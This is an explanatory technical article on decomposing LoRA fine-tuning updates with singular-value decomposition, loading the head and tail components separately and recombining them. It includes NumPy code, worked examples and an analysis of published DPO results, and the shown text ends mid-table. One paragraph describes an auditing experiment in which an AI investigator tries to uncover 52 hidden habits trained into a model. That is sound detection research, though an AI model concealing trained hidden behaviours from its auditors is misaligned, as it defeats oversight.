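# Splitting and Recombining LoRA Updates by Singular-Value Decomposition to Change Model Behaviour

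## What does a LoRA adapter change, and what does singular-value decomposition show about it?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large language model by freezing its weights and training a small set of extra matrices, called the adapter. When the model runs, it adds the adapter's effect to that of its own weights. The adapter therefore contains everything that training changed, and researchers can store it, load it and take it apart. Singular-value decomposition (SVD) splits the adapter's change to each weight matrix into components ranked by size. Researchers can then load only the large components, or combine components from two adapters, and observe how the model behaves.

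### The matrices that an adapter changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of similar blocks. Most of the model's parameters are in the weight matrices of these blocks. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and the entries of W are the weights.

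Each block has an attention part, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Attention uses four matrices. The query and key matrices (q and k) determine how strongly one token draws on another, the value matrix (v) determines what information it draws, and the output matrix (o) converts the result so that the block can add it to the token's vector. In models such as Llama and Qwen, the feed-forward part uses three more matrices. The gate and up matrices each produce a wider vector from the token's vector. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate output and multiplies the result by the up output, entry by entry. The down matrix then narrows the product to the original width.

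LoRA practitioners usually call these seven matrices projections. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method, adapted only the attention matrices, and in most experiments only q and v. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports later work finding that adapting the feed-forward matrices as well improves performance. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts all seven. A model with 32 blocks then has 224 adapted matrices, each with its own update.

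### The LoRA formula

Any fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. LoRA restricts the form that the update can take:

W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + sBA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and it is far smaller than m or n. The product BA is as large as W₀, but it responds to at most r independent directions of input and writes to at most r independent directions of output. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the product is zero and the model begins exactly as the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning in question. (Mao and colleagues print the two starting values the other way round; the product is zero in either case.)

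The factor s scales the product BA. Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, where α is a constant that the user chooses, while Mao and colleagues write α alone. Because implementations differ, Zhang and colleagues use s for whichever convention applies and count it as part of the update. Decomposing BA without s gives the right directions, but the strengths are all off by a factor of s.

LoRA trains and stores far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues count 11,008 × 4,096 = 45,088,768 entries in one feed-forward matrix of LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 60,416 trainable numbers in a rank-4 LoRA adapter for it. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the stored checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting only q and v at rank 4. A user can add sBA to W₀, so that the adapter adds no time when the model runs, and can later subtract it and add another adapter. *Low-Rank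 Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this ability to swap adapters among LoRA's main advantages.

B and A have no fixed meaning individually, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse can change both factors without changing the update. Zhang and colleagues therefore decompose the scaled product rather than B or A separately.

### The kinds of training that produce an update

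LoRA fixes the form of the update and leaves the training objective open. Four kinds of training come up repeatedly in the experiments:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers, token by token.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it needs no separate model to assign rewards.
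- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a correct final number or a program that passes its tests. GRPO, a common algorithm for it, samples several answers per prompt and compares the reward of each with the group's average.
- Full-parameter fine-tuning changes the weights directly, with no B and A. It refers to which numbers the training may alter, so one can combine it with SFT, DPO or RLVR.

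After full-parameter fine-tuning, ΔW is the new matrix minus the old one. SVD also applies to this update, but its rank has no preset limit. Mao and colleagues cite an experimental comparison in which full fine-tuning gave updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA updates. An adapter of rank 64 has at most 64 components per matrix to sort through, whereas a full-parameter update may have thousands.

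### Singular-value decomposition by example

SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or singular component, has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The component takes the amount of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along u. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum of the update.

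The singular-value decomposition of a 2 × 2 update such as ΔW = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], where each inner bracket is a row, can be calculated by hand. The product ΔWᵀΔW is [[25, 20], [20, 25]], which has eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors are the input directions. Applying ΔW to each input direction and dividing by the corresponding singular value gives the output direction.

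| | Larger component | Smaller component |
|---|---|---|
| Strength σ | √45 ≈ 6.71 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Input direction v | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Output direction u | (1, 3)/√10 | (3, −1)/√10 |
| The component as a matrix | [[1.5, 1.5], [4.5, 4.5]] | [[1.5, −1.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] |
| Sum of squared entries | 45 | 5 |

The two matrices in the table add up to ΔW exactly. A split at rank k puts the k largest components in the head and the rest in the tail. Here k = 1, so the head is the larger of the two components. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared norm of ΔW is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the head accounts for 45 of that, or 90%.

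In this example, the head differs from ΔW in every entry, so it is not a selection of ΔW's entries. At the top right, ΔW has 0 and the head has 1.5, which the tail cancels. Golub, Hoffman and Stewart point out in *A Generalization of the Eckart-Young-Mirsky Matrix Approximation Theorem* that the best lower-rank approximation generally differs from the original in every entry. Loading the head alone therefore gives the model a matrix it never had during training.

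The singular values of a matrix are unique. The directions are also unique, up to a change of sign, if no two singular values are equal; UCLA's course notes *The singular value decomposition* give the argument for square matrices. When several values are nearly equal, as they often are far down a spectrum, a slight change in the matrix can rotate the corresponding directions among themselves. It is therefore safer to describe the combined effect of the components with small singular values than the effect of any one of them.

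### What truncation guarantees

Keeping only the head of a matrix has one firm mathematical justification. In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) proved that no matrix of rank k is closer to the original than the sum of its k strongest components, measured by the Frobenius norm of the difference. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values, which is 5 in the example. Deleting the top row of ΔW also leaves a matrix of rank 1, but with a squared error of 9.

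This measure of closeness gives every entry of the matrix equal weight, but how much each entry matters depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the vectors reaching the example matrix on some task all point along (1, −1). The full update turns (1, −1) into (3, −1), while the head turns it into zero, so the whole change comes from the tail, even though the tail has only 10% of the squared norm. On inputs along (1, 1), the whole change comes from the head. The theorem also concerns one matrix at a time, while a model has hundreds with nonlinear steps between them. When the model is close to choosing a different token, a small difference can change its choice and all the text that follows. A small tail may therefore still affect behaviour, and the only way to find out is to run the model.

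Hu and colleagues trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same GPT-3 model, decomposed their A matrices, and measured how far the leading input directions of the two adapters overlapped. Only the top direction overlapped substantially, with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the rank also made little difference to accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. With the query and value matrices adapted, rank 1 reached 73.4% and rank 64 reached 73.5%. They concluded that the directions below the top potentially contain "mostly random noises accumulated during training".

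That is reasonable evidence that a low rank suffices for those tasks, but weaker evidence that the lower components of a trained adapter contribute nothing. The rank-1 adapter was trained separately to fit the whole task into one component, which is different from training a rank-64 adapter and deleting 63 components. Two training runs can also learn different lower directions that are each useful. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the counterexample of a task in a different language from the original training.

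They also measured how much of a frozen query matrix lay in the four leading input and output directions of its rank-4 update. The frozen matrix's projection onto those directions had a norm of 0.32, compared with 21.67 for its own four strongest directions and 0.02 for random ones. The update itself had a norm of 6.91. So the adapter strongly amplified directions that were weakly present in the base model, well above chance but far below its dominant directions.

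Eckart and Young's matrices held people's scores on psychological tests. They called it hypothetical to treat each component as an independent mental ability, and said that doing so would be appropriate if two different groups of people took the same tests and the decompositions yielded the same test directions within reasonable error. The same caution applies to a component of a LoRA update, because the decomposition always produces components, whether or not they correspond to anything the model does.

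### Effective rank and stable rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, regardless of their size. An adapter configured with rank 64 will almost always have that full rank after training, even if one singular value is much larger than the other 63. Two other measures describe how concentrated the spectrum is.

Roy and Vetterli proposed the first of these in *The Effective Rank* in 2007. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, then take exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares. In the example, the singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.562, and the effective rank is about 1.75. The effective rank ranges from 1, when a single component has all the strength, to the ordinary rank, when all components are equally strong.

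Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, here 50/45 ≈ 1.11. *Matrix Effective Rank* notes that it takes less computation because it requires only the matrix entries and the largest singular value, not the full spectrum. Multiplying the matrix by a constant changes neither measure, so neither indicates how large an update is.

Published effective ranks may not be comparable, because some papers compute them from singular values and others from their squares. Zhang and colleagues follow Roy and Vetterli in using the singular values. Del Giudice (2020) computes effective dimension from the eigenvalues of a covariance or correlation matrix, which correspond to squared singular values of the data. Squaring increases the largest components' share of the total. In the 2 × 2 example, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank falls from 1.75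 to 1.38.

The gap is much wider at the size of a real adapter. If the largest of 64 singular values is 10 and the other 63 are all 1, the effective rank is about 53 when computed from the singular values and about 10 when computed from their squares, while the stable rank is 1.6. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

### From task vectors to their parts

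Before the SVD work described here, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) had already treated the change made by fine-tuning as an object in its own right. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, they subtracted a pre-trained model's weights from those of the same model after fine-tuning and called the difference a task vector. They then added this vector to a model, scaled by a multiplier λ that they chose on held-out data. Adding it to the pre-trained model with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

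Their clearest language experiment used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its share to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude changed neither figure, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Adding task vectors also worked in image classifiers. A model with two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. Adding and subtracting task vectors has since become a common benchmark, which *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still uses.

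A task vector, though, has a single multiplier that scales everything the training changed. If fine-tuning taught a model a skill and a bad habit together, subtracting the vector weakens both. SVD splits the update to each matrix into components that can be scaled separately.

One reason to split an update into components is to find out what training did. When a model improves on one kind of question and gets worse on another, the same components may be responsible for both changes, or different ones may be. Reloading a component as an adapter and testing it can distinguish these cases, which comparing the model's scores before and after training cannot do. Zhang and colleagues study this question for preference training, which often improves a model's general conduct while weakening more specialised abilities.

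The other purpose is to change behaviour without retraining. Scaling or deleting a component takes a few matrix operations and needs no training data. But it can change the intended behaviour without affecting others only if different behaviours correspond to different singular components, which the decomposition does not guarantee.

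## How is an adapter split, reloaded and recombined?

Splitting an adapter takes a few lines of linear algebra and doesn't require training data or running the model. The two functions below, written with the Python library NumPy, process one weight matrix at a time, so a program calls them once per adapted matrix. `split` takes B, A, the scaling factor s and the split rank k, and returns the head and the tail as two new pairs of LoRA matrices. `join` adds two parts together.

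```python
import numpy as np

def split(B, A, s, k):
    Qb, Rb = np.linalg.qr(B)                  # B has m rows, r columns
    Qa, Ra = np.linalg.qr(A.T)                # A has r rows, n columns
    U, S, Vt = np.linalg.svd(s * Rb @ Ra.T)   # an r-by-r matrix
    B_new = Qb @ U * np.sqrt(S)
    A_new = (Qa @ Vt.T * np.sqrt(S)).T
    head = B_new[:, :k], A_new[:k]
    tail = B_new[:, k:], A_new[k:]
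    return head, tail

def join(part1, part2):
    B = np.hstack([part1[0], part2[0]])
    A = np.vstack([part1[1], part2[1]])
    return B, A
```

### Decomposing the product rather than its factors

The function decomposes the scaled product sBA because different factors can give the same update. For any invertible G, BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) proves that all such pairs lead to the same singular components, since the decomposition depends only on the product.

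Splitting A alone instead of the product BA can give different heads for the same update. Suppose an adapter stores the 2 × 2 update [[3, 0], [4, 5]] with B equal to the update and A equal to the identity matrix. Multiplying the first column of B by 10 and dividing the first row of A by 10 leaves the product unchanged but makes the second row of A the larger one. Keeping only A's strongest component then reduces the update to [[0, 0], [0, 5]]. If the column is divided by 10 and the row multiplied by 10, the result is [[3, 0], [4, 0]]. These two heads have no nonzero entry in common, and each has a squared error of 25, compared with 5 for the true head, which is the strongest component of the product.

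Hu and colleagues compared their rank-8 and rank-64 adapters by decomposing the A matrices, so the order of the directions they compared depended partly on how training happened to divide each update between B and A.

Han and colleagues also measured how much the ambiguity matters in practice. They trained 10,177 adapters for an image generator, each on photographs of one celebrity, and then trained networks to predict 40 facial attributes from an adapter's weights alone. Their own network, which takes singular components as input, reached a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over the attributes) of 50.4 out of 100, while a simple network given B and A directly reached 7.7. The two networks also differ in design, so the gap may not come from the input alone. But when Han and colleagues gave B and A to their own network, its scores fell to roughly the level of the other networks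 that used B and A.

### A cheap route to the singular components

A rank-64 update to an 11,008 × 4,096 feed-forward matrix has at most 64 nonzero singular values, so decomposing the full matrix wastes nearly all the computation.

QR factorisation avoids the waste. It writes a tall matrix as a product QR, where the columns of Q have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, and R is a small triangular matrix. Applied to B and to the transpose of A, it gives

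B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A,

so that

sBA = Q_B (s R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The middle matrix is only r × r. Its singular-value decomposition is ÛΣV̂ᵀ, and the directions for the full update are U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. Multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of U and V are still orthogonal, and the singular values in Σ are exactly those of the full update.

This shortcut comes from a 1986 paper by Heath and colleagues on the SVD of a product of two matrices. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (Kumaravelu, Gupta and Srijith, 2026) applies it to adapters. The paper puts the shortcut at on the order of (m + n)r² + r³ operations, against mn² for directly decomposing a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is the larger number. For the feed-forward matrix above at rank 64, that is about 62 million operations against 185 billion, a ratio of nearly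 3,000. These formulas ignore constant factors, and hardware narrows the gap. On the adapters that Han and colleagues timed, the direct method took 73 milliseconds per matrix and the QR route took 0.78 milliseconds. The singular values differed by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which Han and colleagues attribute mainly to rounding.

The saving matters mainly in experiments that repeat the split after every training step, as Zhang and colleagues do using the QR route. Full-parameter fine-tuning produces no small factors to start from, so one has to decompose the full matrix.

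### Splitting at rank k

The components are sorted strongest first, so the head is the first k columns of the new B with the first k rows of the new A, and the tail is the remaining columns and rows. Zhang and colleagues use k = 16 on adapters of rank 64, which gives a head of rank 16 and a tail of rank up to 48. They compute the tail by subtracting the head from the update, which gives the same matrix as multiplying the remaining columns and rows.

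Because singular directions are unique only up to sign, two programs may return opposite directions for the same matrix. This does not affect reloading, because u and v reverse together and the reversals cancel. To compare adapters, however, a researcher must either fix a sign convention, as Han and colleagues do, or ignore the sign. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) ignore it in *Spectral Surgery* by taking the absolute value of the similarity when they compare leading output directions across a model's layers.

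Near-equal singular values cause more trouble, because a small change in the update can rotate the singular directions a lot. The matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] has its two singular directions along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 shifts the singular values by only about 0.006 but rotates the directions by about 32 degrees. A split at k = 1 would then give a visibly different head for almost the same update. When the last singular value in the head is clearly larger than the first in the tail, as with 6.71 and 2.24 in the running example, a small change in the update changes the head only slightly. It helps to check those two values before reading much into a particular split.

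Where the spectrum is flat, comparing the spaces spanned by several directions is safer than comparing single directions. Tian and colleagues compare two spaces by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. This average is 1 when two sets of m directions span the same space. For random sets it is about m divided by the number of dimensions, or 0.004 for 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional model.

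### Writing a part as an adapter

LoRA software expects a B and an A, so each part needs to return to that form. Zhang and colleagues divide each singular value equally between the two factors:

B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V contain only the components of the part in question. In the running example, the head has strength √45, whose square root is about 2.59. Multiplying the output direction (1, 3)/√10 by 2.59 gives the column B = (0.82, 2.46), and multiplying the input direction (1, 1)/√2 by 2.59 gives the row A = (1.83, 1.83). The product BA is the head, [[1.5, 1.5], [4.5, 4.5]]. The same calculation for the tail gives B = (1.42, −0.47) and A = (1.06, −1.06).

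The new adapter must load with a scaling factor of 1, because the decomposition already includes s. This is easy to get wrong in software that computes the factor as α divided by the rank. For example, an adapter with α = 128 and rank 64 has s = 2. If its rank-16 head keeps the old α, the software applies the head at 128/16 = 8 times its correct strength. Setting α equal to the new rank gives a factor of 1.

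Some software requires every adapter to have the same rank. A part can be padded to the required size by adding columns of zeros to B and matching rows of zeros to A, which doesn't change their product. The rank-1 head above becomes a rank-2 adapter with B = [[0.82, 0], [2.46, 0]] and A = [[1.83, 1.83], [0, 0]].

The model runs equally well when the strength is divided between B and A in other ways. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) sets B = U and A = ΣVᵀ, which puts all of the strength into A. The top row of A then points in the input direction to which the adapter responds most strongly, and LAG uses each adapter's top row to shortlist adapters from a library of 1,000 for each token.

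The division does matter if training continues. *RefLoRA* (2025) points out that two factor pairs with the same product give the same output and the same loss, yet a step of gradient descent can move the weights differently. If Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the update and η is the learning rate, one small step changes BA by approximately

−η(ΓAᵀA + BBᵀΓ).

When the singular values are divided equally between the factors, AᵀA is VΣVᵀ and BBᵀ is UΣUᵀ. When A holds all of them, the products are VΣ²Vᵀ and UUᵀ, so the division changes how fast strong components learn relative to weak ones. A padded slot is zero in both factors, so both its gradients are zero and plain gradient descent leaves it at zero.

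### Joining parts

To combine two parts, `join` places their B matrices side by side and stacks their A matrices:

[B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where the semicolon means that A₂ goes below A₁. The result is the exact sum of the two updates, and its rank is at most the sum of their ranks. A rank-16 head from one adapter and a rank-48 tail from another fit into a rank-64 adapter. A user who wants a part at half strength can halve its B before joining.

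Adding the factors gives the wrong update, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ in addition to the intended B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. For the head and tail of the example, it gives approximately [[6.46, 1.73], [5.73, 1.54]] instead of the correct [[3, 0], [4, 5]].

Parts from one adapter have orthogonal directions, so their squared norms add. For example, parts with squared norms of 45 and 5 combine to give 50. Parts from two different adapters generally overlap and may reinforce or partly cancel each other. The joined adapter's norm then can't be predicted from the norms of its parts, and its columns are no longer singular components of the sum. The sum must be decomposed again to find its spectrum, or to reduce its rank if the joined rank exceeds what the software allows. Reducing the rank makes the sum approximate.

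### How many components to keep

No theorem determines where a head should end, and published experiments differ widely. Zhang and colleagues keep a quarter of an adapter's components. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, test the single strongest component and the top 1%. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) also keeps 1%, calculated from the smaller dimension of each matrix and rounded up. For a matrix of 11,008 × 4,096, that is 41 components, which is about 1% of what a full-parameter update can contain but almost two-thirds of a rank-64 adapter. "The top 1%" in one paper and "the head" in another may therefore be very different things.

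The choice of k can determine the result. In a small experiment in *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI investigator used a model's answers to make ten guesses about the 52 hidden habits that training had given it. With every update cut to rank 1, the investigator identified none of the habits, and at ranks 2 and 3 it identified three. This adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those of the adapters on which the post had first tried rank 1, and the post suggests using stable rank to choose k. The post acknowledges that the test was brief, but it is a good reason to report results at several values of k.

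Using the same k for every matrix also ignores differences between modules. Kumaravelu and colleagues instead pool the singular values from the whole adapter and apply a single cut-off. A user can set the cut-off to reach a chosen average rank or to keep a chosen share of the total squared norm. Modules with many large singular values then keep more components, and some modules may lose their update altogether.

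One experiment reduced rank-16 adapters to an average rank of 4 with the pooled cut-off, and to exactly rank 4 in every module with a uniform split. The pooled cut-off scored 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points higher on all eight tests, four of image classification and four of language understanding. The models were fairly small encoders that classify images or text, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to models that generate long answers. The pooled cut-off also relies on a singular value of 0.01 mattering equally in every module, which may not be true because some modules receive larger input vectors than others.

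### Which modules to edit

Zhang and colleagues split all seven projections in every block. Tian and colleagues train adapters on the usual set of projections but edit only the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix. Both matrices add their outputs directly to the vector that passes from block to block, and Tian and colleagues found that the matrices' output directions were similar across layers. Tian and colleagues' method keeps every component and changes its strength, so a rank-16 adapter on the 32-block Llama-3.1-8B has 2 × 32 × 16 = 1,024 strengths to adjust.

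An experimenter must also decide what happens to the remaining modules. Tian and colleagues keep the trained update in those modules. Cai and colleagues, in one of their tests, add rank-1 updates to about a third of the modules and leave the others as they were in the base model. Both are experiments on "selected modules", but the first tests whether an edit improves a complete adapter, while the second tests how much a few modules can achieve alone.

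Full-parameter training also changes parameters outside the decomposed matrices. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* adds its reconstructed updates to the attention and feed-forward matrices and leaves every other parameter at its starting value. Any difference from the fully trained model therefore reflects the loss of those other changes as well as the loss of the tails.

### How strongly to load a part

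A part can go back into the model at its own strength, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, or at a higher or lower one. Norm matching multiplies it by

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖ΔW_part‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. In the example the factor is √(50/45) ≈ 1.05 for the head and √(50/5) ≈ 3.16 for the tail. A component with 1% of the squared norm would become ten times stronger.

Loading a part at its own strength shows what it does at the magnitude training gave it. Norm matching scales the part up to the whole update's magnitude to test whether its directions would be enough at that strength. This is a reasonable test, but training never produced the scaled-up part, and the norm-matched head and tail no longer add up to the original update. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports norm-matched heads that recover more than 100% of the full update's gain on two sets of competition mathematics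 problems. A second run with the heads at their own strength would be needed to tell how much of that comes from the directions and how much from the amplification.

The norm has to be stated exactly because the rescaling factor depends on it. Cai and colleagues call theirs the "L2 norm", which for matrices often means the largest singular value. With that norm, the factor for the strongest component would always be 1 and the rescaling would do nothing, so they presumably mean the Frobenius norm. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives the same formula with an explicit Frobenius norm. Tian and colleagues offer another option, which keeps the sum of the singular values constant after an edit. For the head of the example, this gives a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.05 for Frobenius matching.

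Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of their norm-matched rank-1 updates by multiplying them by a factor λ. The model's reasoning performance rose quickly with λ, levelled off, and peaked at a λ of about 0.7, below full norm matching (λ = 1). Testing a single strength can therefore understate what a part can do, and testing several is more informative. Testing several also gives the experimenter more chances to pick a lucky score, so the final comparison should use questions that were not used to choose λ.

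### Weights add exactly, behaviour need not

The head and the tail sum to the update, but their separate effects on behaviour may not sum to the update's effect. The running example shows why. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the frozen weights alone would give −2 as the first output. Suppose also that a ReLU follows, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

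| Part loaded | Change to the first output | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Head | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tail | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Head and tail | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm-matched head | 1.58 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Norm-matched tail | 4.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

Neither the head nor the tail alone changes the final output at its original strength, but together they raise it from 0 to 1. After norm matching, the tail alone has a larger effect than the full update, and the head still has none.

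Llama and Qwen models use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, but they have many other places where the effects of the head and tail fail to add. The attention score between two tokens is a product of a query and a key. If both matrices have updates, the full adapter's score includes a term that multiplies the head of the query update by the tail of the key update. That term is absent when only the heads or only the tails are loaded. The feed-forward part multiplies the gate output by the up output, which creates similar cross terms. Choosing the next token also introduces a threshold.

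An experiment can measure this non-additivity if it scores four versions of the model: the base model, the head alone, the tail alone and the full adapter. The quantity

full − head − tail + base

is zero when the two effects add, and it is 1 in the ReLU example. Loading the head alone is also the same as deleting the tail from the full adapter, so these four scores cover deletion as well as isolation. If the tail alone scores the same as the base model, the full adapter may still depend on it, and the comparison between the head alone and the full adapter is the one that can tell.

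## What does each part do when it is loaded alone?

For each of two adapters, Zhang and colleagues scored all four versions of the model (the base model alone, and with the head, the tail or the full adapter loaded). They trained both adapters with DPO from the same base model and varied only the mix of training tasks. The mix for Run-Direct gave more weight to short tasks, which the model can solve by extracting something from the prompt, transforming it or doing a shallow computation. The mix for Run-Deliberate gave more weight to tasks that the model has to break into several steps.

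Zhang and colleagues split each rank-64 adapter at k = 16 and loaded each part at its own strength. The head and tail of a run come from the same checkpoint, so the versions differ only in which part the model has loaded.

### The test questions

All the tasks are synthetic, and a program computes the correct answer to each. The model must write its answer after the marker "FINAL:", and only an exact match in the text after the marker counts as correct. The model always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling does not affect the scores. There are three kinds of test:

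- In-distribution tests have the same bias as the training tasks.
- Out-of-distribution tests require the model to transfer what it learned beyond that bias.
- TRAP tests aim to expose shortcuts, brittle pattern matching and needlessly elaborate reasoning.

Each test comes in a standard wording and in a reworded version with the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues do not name the base model for this experiment. It may be Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model that they trained on synthetic preferences elsewhere in the paper, and the low base scores would fit a model of that size. They say the in-distribution test follows the bias of each run, but the base model's scores are identical in both runs. The two adapters therefore probably answered the same questions, which may match one run's training better than the other's.

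### The accuracy of each version

The table gives the fraction of correct answers.

| Version | In-distribution | In-distribution, reworded | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution, reworded | TRAP | TRAP, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (both runs) | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.329 | 0.255 |
| Run-Direct, full adapter | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
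| Run-Direct, head alone | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.212 | 0.051 |
| Run-Direct, tail alone | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.319 | 0.259 |
| Run-Deliberate, full adapter | 0.210 | 0.249 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.460 | 0.538 |
| Run-Deliberate, head alone | 0.026 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.144 | 0.454 | 0.445 |
| Run-Deliberate, tail alone | 0.159 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.299 | 0.265 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tail alone stays close to the base model, while the head alone "carries the visible departure from the base model". They add that the head's effect depends on the run. They call the head brittle in Run-Direct, but note that in Run-Deliberate it does better out of distribution than either the base model or the full adapter, and stays close to the full adapter on TRAP. They therefore think the head carries the main effect that the training tasks induced, besides being the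 largest piece of the update.

The table supports the paper's claim about the tail, since all 12 of the tail's scores are within 0.030 of the base model's. The claim about the head is harder to accept, because the head could change the base model's scores a lot without reproducing the effect of training. In Run-Direct, the full adapter raises the standard in-distribution score from 0.161 to 0.226, while the head alone lowers it to 0.007, losing most of the base model's accuracy. The full adapter improves five of the six scores, and the head alone makes all six worse.

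Loaded alone, the Run-Deliberate head reproduces most of the trained change on TRAP but moves scores in the opposite direction on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. On TRAP it reaches 0.454, almost the full adapter's 0.460, and on the reworded version it recovers about two-thirds of the gain. On the in-distribution tests it again falls far below the base model. Out of distribution, it roughly doubles the base model's score in the standard wording, while the full adapter reduces that score to nearly zero.

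Very low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that solves the problem but leaves out the marker scores zero, just like a model that produces nonsense. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each version wrote the marker, so a score of 0.007 could mean that the model lost the ability to solve the problems, stopped writing the marker, or both. Counting the missing markers would help separate these explanations.

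### The distance between versions

To compare versions over all the tests at once, Zhang and colleagues use the mean absolute difference (MAD). It takes the difference between two versions on each of the six scores, ignores the sign and averages the results:

MAD(u, v) = (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + … + |u₆ − v₆|) / 6.

In Run-Direct, the six differences between the tail alone and the base model are 0.004, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002, 0.010 and 0.004, which average 0.0045. Zhang and colleagues report the figures in the first and last rows of the table below, and the other three rows are calculated from their accuracy scores.

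| Versions compared | Run-Direct | Run-Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Tail alone and base model | 0.0045 | 0.0087 |
| Full adapter and base model | 0.1018 | 0.1108 |
| Head alone and base model | 0.1105 | 0.1190 |
| Full adapter and tail alone | 0.1037 | 0.1142 |
| Full adapter and head alone | 0.2047 | 0.1248 |

In both runs, the full adapter's scores are closer to those of the untrained base model, and to those of the tail alone, than to those of the head alone. The head moves the scores about as far from the base model's as the full adapter does, but largely in other directions. In Run-Direct, the directions are almost exactly opposite. The distance between the full adapter and the head is 0.205, close to the maximum possible distance of 0.212, which is the sum of their distances from the base model.

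MAD compares accuracies, and two models can reach the same accuracy by answering different questions correctly. If the tail fixed 5% of the answers and spoiled another 5%, its MAD from the base model would still be zero. The small distances for the tail therefore show only that it barely changes average accuracy. Measuring its effect on behaviour would require counting how many individual answers change.

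### The effect of each part depends on the other

On the standard in-distribution test in Run-Direct, the head changes the base score by −0.154 and the tail changes it by −0.004. If these effects simply added, the full adapter would score 0.003, but it scores 0.226. The gap of 0.223 is the interaction, full − head − tail + base. The interactions for all 12 comparisons are:

| Test | Run-Direct | Run-Deliberate |
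|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.223 | 0.186 |
| In-distribution, reworded | 0.215 | 0.186 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.012 | −0.159 |
| Out-of-distribution, reworded | 0.040 | −0.119 |
| TRAP | 0.304 | 0.036 |
| TRAP, reworded | 0.439 | 0.083 |

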